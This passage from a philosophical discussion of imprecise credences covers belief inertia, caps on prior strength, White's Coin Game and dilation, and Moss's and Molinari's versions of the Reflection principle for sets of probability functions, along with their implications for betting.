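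Saying exactly what the rule should forbid is harder. Regularity is too strict in some cases. Every Beta distribution gives probability 0 to the hypothesis that the coin's bias is *exactly* 0.8, and no series of tosses can change that, but someone with such a prior can still learn what to expect of the next toss. Yet requiring only that *some* evidence could move your credence is not enough. Rinard's urn would pass that test, because a white marble would take your credence in H1 to 0. Vallinder's coin would also pass, since 80 heads in 100 tosses move your credence from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.4, 0.8). Passing the test does not guarantee in either case that your credence will converge on the truth.

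### Limiting the strength of members

The obvious way to avoid inertia in the coin case is to cap the strength s of each member. If s is at most 10, your credence after 80 heads in 100 tosses is about (0.764, 0.8). But a cap is a pointwise rule, because you can check each member's strength separately.

Bradley objects that Moss was too quick to infer inertia from maximal imprecision, and argues that inertia does not affect a large class of imprecise credences. Even if your initial credence in heads is (0, 1), you can learn if there is a cap on s, the number of tosses a prior counts for. Suppose the priors' means can be anything between 0 and 1 but s is at most 10. After h heads in n tosses, your credence runs from h/(n + 10) to (h + 10)/(n + 10), so 80 heads in 100 tosses take it from (0, 1) to about (0.727, 0.818). Joyce's extremists do not cause inertia here, because they are weak enough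 for the evidence to move them. Bradley credits the basic idea to Walley's 1991 book. He also thinks that the rule that prevents inertia in this case isn't global.

Bradley's defence doesn't extend to Rinard's urn. All the members there update on a green marble in the same way and differ only in their initial credence in H1, so the extreme members *are* the stubborn ones. If you start at (0, 1) and update by conditionalization, you will stay there as long as the marbles are green. You can learn from them only if your initial credences in H1 exclude values close to 0.

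One must also decide where to set the cap. Suppose your coin keeps landing heads 80 percent of the time, and your initial means lie between 0.4 and 0.6. With a cap of 10, your range will shrink to a width of 0.01 after 390 tosses. With a cap of 1,000, this will take 39,000. Bradley thinks the choice should reflect how much risk a person is willing to take in forming opinions. Someone with a low cap reaches conclusions sooner, but an unusual run of early tosses will mislead her more.

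This won't satisfy people who accept imprecise credences because they think beliefs should depend on evidence alone. In *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*, William Peden points out that the evidence doesn't determine how much to trim off the ends of the range from 0 to 1, so two people with the same evidence could rationally have different credences. A cap on strength faces the same difficulty. Peden prefers Henry Kyburg's theory of imprecise probability, which he argues avoids inertia without giving up the idea that beliefs should depend only on evidence.

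Rinard agrees that any exact endpoints would be arbitrary, but proposes reading them differently. On her proposal, describing someone's credence as [0.00001, 0.99999] rules out every number outside the range and leaves open which numbers inside it might be that person's credence. If we describe your initial credence in H1 this way, six green marbles are enough to put every remaining candidate above 0.9. So you can learn from the marbles even if nobody can specify the exact endpoints of your credence.

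Moss could use a similar idea to answer Bradley. Instead of setting a particular cap, she could require *some* upper limit on the strength of the members in the coin case, and some lower limit above 0 on their initial credences in H1 in the urn case. These rules are global, because each member satisfies them individually but the unlimited sets do not. They also guarantee that your credence will eventually converge on the truth, which a rule against inertness alone does not. And unlike a cap of 10, they allow a person to have a single probability function with a strength of 1,000. But each person would still have to settle on a limit that her evidence does not determine, so anyone who accepts these rules must give up Joyce's policy.

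## Dilation and deference to your future self

Belief inertia stops evidence from narrowing a wide credence. In White's best-known objection to imprecise credences, seemingly irrelevant evidence makes a precise credence as wide as possible.

### The Coin Game

Let p be a proposition you have no evidence about. Jack knows whether it is true. He takes a coin you know is fair and paints over both faces, so that you can't tell heads from tails. He then writes "p" on one face and "not-p" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He tosses the coin, and you see it land with "p" facing up. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

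Suppose your credence in p is (0, 1), and let m be a member of your representor with m(p) = x. The coin is fair and the toss has nothing to do with p, so m gives heads 0.5 and treats heads and p as independent. The face marked "p" shows if p is true and the coin lands heads, which has probability x/2, or if p is false and the coin lands tails, which has probability (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1/2 whatever x is, so

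m(heads | "p" shows) = (x/2) / (1/2) = x.

If "not-p" shows instead, the same calculation gives 1 − x. Since x can be any value between 0 and 1, your credence in heads goes from exactly 0.5 to the interval (0, 1) whichever face shows.

Statisticians knew about dilation long before White wrote about it in 2010. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld sent an example to the statistician I. J. Good after he published a 1967 paper on the value of evidence, and Good mentioned it in print in 1974. Walley, Seidenfeld and others studied the mathematics of dilation in the 1990s.

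White turned the example into an objection by listing five claims that cannot all be true. Let R be your representor before the toss and R⁺ your representor after you see the coin.

1. R[p] = (0, 1), because you have no evidence about p.
2. R[heads] = {0.5}, because you know the coin is fair.
3. R⁺[heads] = R⁺[p], because you now know that heads and p are either both true or both false.
4. R⁺[p] = R[p], because the toss tells you nothing about p.
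5. R⁺[heads] = R[heads], because the face you saw tells you nothing about heads.

Hardly anyone disputes the second and third claims. If you gave up the fourth, your credence in p could become exactly 0.5 when you saw the coin. But it would do so whichever face showed, so it seems you should have started at 0.5. If you instead conditionalize every member of your set of credence functions, you give up the fifth claim. White thinks this is no better, and he gives up the first claim and holds that your credence in p should have been 0.5 all along.

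He has several reasons for keeping the fifth claim. You know the chance of heads, and you have seen nothing that seems to bear on how the coin landed. Someone whose credence dilates seems to bet badly, especially over many tosses. You also know before the toss that your credence in heads will soon be (0, 1), so Reflection seems to require that it be (0, 1) already, which is absurd for a fair coin. Moss can answer the argument from Reflection with her principles.

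### Joyce's defence and Topey's reply

Joyce accepts that your credence in heads should dilate. Topey quotes him in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* as calling the result "entirely unavoidable on any view that allows imprecise probabilities". Joyce answers the argument from Reflection by saying that you know in advance only the range of your future beliefs about heads, not the beliefs themselves. A credence function in your set that gives p 0.9 will give heads 0.9 if "p" shows and 0.1 if "not-p" shows, so the two possible outcomes leave you with different, complementary sets of beliefs.

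This is less strange if we imagine a group of people who have precise but different credences in p, and who all give heads 0.5. When they see "p", each of them changes their credence in heads to match their credence in p. They now disagree about heads, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, none of them has reasoned badly.

Topey replies that some differences between possible future states of mind are irrelevant to Reflection. Mark is trying to remember who came to his birthday party. His credence is 0.3 that Amanda came, 0.7 that Becky came and 0.7 that Carl came. He knows that a friend will tell him either that Amanda came if and only if Becky did, or that Amanda came if and only if Carl did. Either way, his credence that Amanda came will become 0.5. His credences about Becky and Carl will depend on which he hears, but plainly his credence about Amanda should be 0.5 now. Topey thinks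 the difference Joyce relies on is irrelevant in the same way.

But Mark has a reason to move to 0.5 that does not apply in the Coin Game. A probability function's current value for a proposition is a weighted average of its values after each possible piece of evidence. If Mark's single function will give 0.5 either way, it must give 0.5 now. In the Coin Game, each member's value for heads will become either x or 1 − x, with equal probability. These average to 0.5, which the member already gives heads, so no member needs to change.

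Topey also argues that after "p" shows, your attitude to heads must be the same as your attitude to p, and after "not-p" shows, it must be the same as your attitude to not-p. The toss doesn't change your attitude to either p or not-p. So if your two possible attitudes to heads differ, as Joyce holds, you must have had different attitudes to p and not-p from the start, although you had no evidence for either.

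Joyce could accept this conclusion. If one member of the representor gives 0.9 to p and 0.1 to not-p, another gives them the reverse, so swapping p and not-p throughout would leave the representor unchanged. A lack of evidence seems to require no more even-handedness than that. If every member also had to give p and not-p the same value, they would all have to give p exactly 0.5, which is what White wants to establish. Joyce still needs to explain what present beliefs *should* have in common with future ones, because it is hard to deny that we should defer in some way to a better-informed self.

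### Reflection for precise credences

Van Fraassen proposed Reflection in 1984 for people with a single probability function. Let m be your present function and m⁺ the one you will have at some later time. For every proposition A and number r, the principle requires that

m(A | m⁺(A) = r) = r.

The principle has well-known exceptions. If you expect a drug to convince you that you can fly, you should not become confident now that you can. You also need not defer to a future self who has forgotten something you know. The principle is plausible when you are sure that your credences will change only because you respond rationally to true evidence.

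R. A. Briggs showed in 2009 that in such cases it follows from the probability axioms. Suppose you will learn which one of a list of incompatible possibilities is true, and you are certain both of your present credences and that you will update by conditionalization. Let E₁, …, Eₖ be the possibilities that would bring your credence in A to r. To suppose that your future credence will be r is then to suppose that one of these is true. On that supposition, your credence in A is

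[m(E₁) × m(A | E₁) + … + m(Eₖ) × m(A | Eₖ)] / [m(E₁) + … + m(Eₖ)].

This is a weighted average of m(A | E₁), …, m(A | Eₖ). Each of these is r, so the average is r.

### Value, Identity and Pointwise Reflection

Moss compares three ways of extending the principle to representors. R is now your present representor and R⁺ your future one.

- *Value Reflection:* on the supposition that R⁺[A] = S, the set of values that the members of R give to A is S.
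- *Identity Reflection:* on the supposition that R⁺ is a particular representor T, your representor is T.
- *Pointwise Reflection:* on the supposition that R⁺[A] = S, every member of R gives A a value in S.

White's argument needs Value Reflection, which the Coin Game violates. You are certain that your future range for heads will be (0, 1), so supposing this changes nothing, and every credence function in your current set still gives heads 0.5. When the set contains only one function, Value Reflection is the same as van Fraassen's principle. But Briggs's derivation doesn't extend to Value Reflection in general, because the functions in a set can swap values without changing the set's range.

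Identity Reflection holds in the Coin Game. You will end up with one of two representors, either one whose members are all certain that "p" showed or one whose members are all certain that "not-p" showed. Supposing that you will have the first amounts to supposing that "p" will show, and if you conditionalize each member of your present representor on that, you get exactly the first representor.

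Topey and Miriam Schoenfield both worried that such a principle would hardly ever be usable, since nobody knows their whole future state of belief. Moss replies that you don't need to know it. Suppose you are sure only that every member of tomorrow's representor will give rain a probability between 0.15 and 0.25. Identity Reflection then requires each member of your present representor to give rain a probability in that range, conditional on any representor you might have tomorrow. Each present member's unconditional probability for rain is a weighted average of these conditional probabilities, so it must also lie between 0.15 and 0.25.

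This shows that Identity Reflection has consequences for ordinary people, but it may still be hard to apply. Molinari (2024, *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences*) takes Moss's remaining worry to be that we rarely have opinions conditional on anything as detailed as a complete representor. Pointwise Reflection is a pointwise constraint in Moss's sense, and applying it requires only the future range for one proposition. The Coin Game satisfies it, since 0.5 lies in (0, 1).

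### The last step of Moss's derivation

Moss derives Pointwise Reflection from the probability axioms and assumptions like Briggs's. Let E₁, …, Eₖ be the possibilities that would give you the future range S for A. For any member m, the value m(A | R⁺[A] = S) is a weighted average of m(A | E₁), …, m(A | Eₖ). These numbers can differ, but each is in S, because S is the set of the members' values for A whichever of E₁, …, Eₖ you learn. Moss concludes that their average is in S.

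That last step is valid if S is an interval, but an average of values from a set with gaps can fall into a gap. Molinari gives a counterexample, in which you play the Coin Game with a representor that has only two members, giving p 0.4 and 0.6. The failure is more striking with 0.1 and 0.9:

| | m1 | m2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of p | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability of heads before the toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
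| Probability of heads if "p" shows | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability of heads if "not-p" shows | 0.9 | 0.1 |

You are certain that your range for heads will be {0.1, 0.9}. Pointwise Reflection therefore requires both members to give heads either 0.1 or 0.9 now, but both give it 0.5. Identity Reflection still holds, for the same reason as before. Each member updates by conditionalization and gives credence 1 to the coin being fair, so the problem must be with Pointwise Reflection.

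Molinari describes two repairs. One is to replace S with its convex hull, which is S with every average of its values added. Your present credence in heads would then have to lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and it does. The other, which Molinari prefers, is to apply the principle only to convex representors. Conditionalization never makes a convex representor non-convex, so no gaps can appear later.

The second repair is awkward for Moss, who has doubts about convexity because of Jeffrey's objection. But the derivation also works under a weaker condition, that you can get from any member of the set to any other by changing the probabilities gradually without leaving the set. The range for every proposition is then an interval, and remains one after you conditionalize on anything to which every member gives positive probability. For example, the set of all functions that treat draws from two mystery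 urns as independent, and give black any probability between 0 and 1 for each urn, isn't convex but meets this condition, so Pointwise Reflection follows for it. Moss could therefore require intervals and keep independence. That requirement is itself global, because removing members from the middle of a set can leave a gap.

### Deferring to suspended judgment

In his abstract, Molinari calls Pointwise Reflection strictly weaker than Identity Reflection. His proof assumes that the future representor is convex and that your future self will be certain what its representor is. Without convexity the claim is false, because the two-member Coin Game satisfies Identity Reflection but violates Pointwise Reflection.

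He also strengthens Pointwise Reflection to cover expected values as well as probabilities. Suppose exactly one of three horses will win, and three functions give the horses the probabilities (2/3, 1/3, 0), (1/3, 0, 2/3) and (2/3, 0, 1/3). One representor contains the first two functions and all their weighted averages, and another contains all three functions and all their weighted averages. The two representors have the same range for every proposition about the winner, but they differ on a bet that gains $3 if the first horse wins, loses $3 if the second wins, and otherwise pays nothing. Every function in the smaller representor gives the bet an expected value of exactly $1, while those in the larger one give it expected values ranging from $1 to $2. A principle restricted to probabilities could not distinguish deferring to one representor from deferring to the other.

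Molinari divides Identity Reflection into two halves. On the supposition that your future representor is T, *Subset Reflection* requires every member of your current representor to be in T, and *Superset Reflection* requires every member of T to be in your current representor. Under his assumptions, the strengthened version of Pointwise Reflection is equivalent to Subset Reflection.

He illustrates what this leaves out with a case of deference to another person. Lucy reads only newspapers that favour the Democrats. If the polls look good for the party, her papers report them and her credence in a Democratic win is 0.9. Otherwise they print nothing about the polls, and her credence is [0.01, 0.99]. Martha and Stewart would both adopt Lucy's credence if they learned it was 0.9. If they learned it was [0.01, 0.99], Martha would adopt that range too, but Stewart would settle on exactly 0.5. Both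 satisfy Pointwise Reflection, though Martha seems to defer to Lucy more fully.

This matters for Moss because she holds that imprecision is suspended judgment. On that view, Subset Reflection requires you to share the probabilistic beliefs you expect to have, and Superset Reflection requires you to share your future suspensions of judgment. Superset Reflection is a global rule, and Moss argues that no pointwise rule can require anyone to suspend judgment. So if deference includes suspending judgment when a better-informed self would, Pointwise Reflection cannot fully capture deference.

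White might use this to restate his objection. Before the toss you believe that heads is exactly 0.5 likely, and you know that you will soon suspend judgment about that, so he could ask why you shouldn't suspend it now. Identity Reflection doesn't require you to, because it applies to complete future representors and you don't know which of the two you will have. It is also not unusual to know that you will lose a belief about probability. With Joyce's random urn, someone with precise credences knows that a single draw will move her credence in black away from 0.5. But she will then have another definite opinion, whereas after the Coin Game you will have none, so some of the strangeness remains.

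Molinari favours Identity Reflection as the principle for deferring to your future self. He proves that it holds if you are certain to update by conditionalization and every member of your representor gives every possibility positive probability, whether or not the representor is convex. If you know what your future representor will be, you know what evidence you will have learned, and conditionalizing on that evidence gives you that representor. Pointwise Reflection is then best seen as a consequence of Identity Reflection that is easier to check, provided the ranges have no gaps.

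### Known chances and bets

None of these principles explains why your credence in heads should change when you know that the coin is fair. Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum (2015) partly explain this in *Intuitive Dilation?*. In the Coin Game you learn that the coin landed heads if and only if p is true, and learning a biconditional has surprising effects even on precise credences. If you are 0.9 confident of p and see "p" on top, you should become 0.9 confident of heads. This holds even if you know that the coin is fair, because a known chance settles your credence only when you have no other evidence about the outcome.

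White can answer that you have no opinion about p in the original game, so seeing "p" gives you no such evidence. But the face that shows is irrelevant to heads only according to members that give p exactly 0.5, so a person who declines to give p that value has no basis for treating the face as irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia acknowledges a problem with this defence. Many people like imprecise credences because a wide range seems to indicate poor evidence, but here your range widens although you have gained evidence and lost none.

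Dilation's effect on betting is harder to explain away. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and pays $3 if the coin landed heads. Before you look at the coin, buying the ticket has an expected profit of $0.50 on every credence function in your representor. After you look, the expected profit ranges from a loss of $1 to a gain of $2. If you choose by the lowest expected value, you will buy the ticket before looking and refuse it afterwards, so you would pay up to $0.50 not to see the coin. Good (1967) showed, roughly, that for people with precise credences, free evidence never makes a decision worse in expectation.

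Moss's account of choice in *Credal Dilemmas* does better here than the lowest-value rule. Suppose you identify throughout with a member that gives p 0.2. If "p" shows, you will refuse the ticket. If "not-p" shows, you will be 0.8 confident of heads and value the ticket at $1.40 more than it costs. Looking is therefore worth half of $1.40, or $0.70, which is more than the $0.50 from buying without looking. Looking is never worth less than $0.50 if you stay with the same member, whichever one you choose.

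Suppose Jack tosses the same coin a hundred times and offers you a ticket after each toss, when you have seen which face landed up. About fifty tosses will land heads whether or not p is true, so if you buy every ticket you are nearly certain to gain about $50. If you always act on the member of your set that gives p a probability of 0.2, you will buy only when "not-p" shows, and will gain about $100 if p is false and lose about $50 if it is true. White could complain that you have no evidence to justify that gamble, though someone with a precise credence of 0.2 would take it too. If you instead switch members between tosses, favouring a low probability for p whenever "p" shows and a high one whenever "not-p" shows, you may refuse every ticket and gain nothing. Moss's defence is the one she gave for Elga's two bets, that people rarely change their minds so quickly. But if the tosses were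 weeks apart, her account could permit all hundred refusals.
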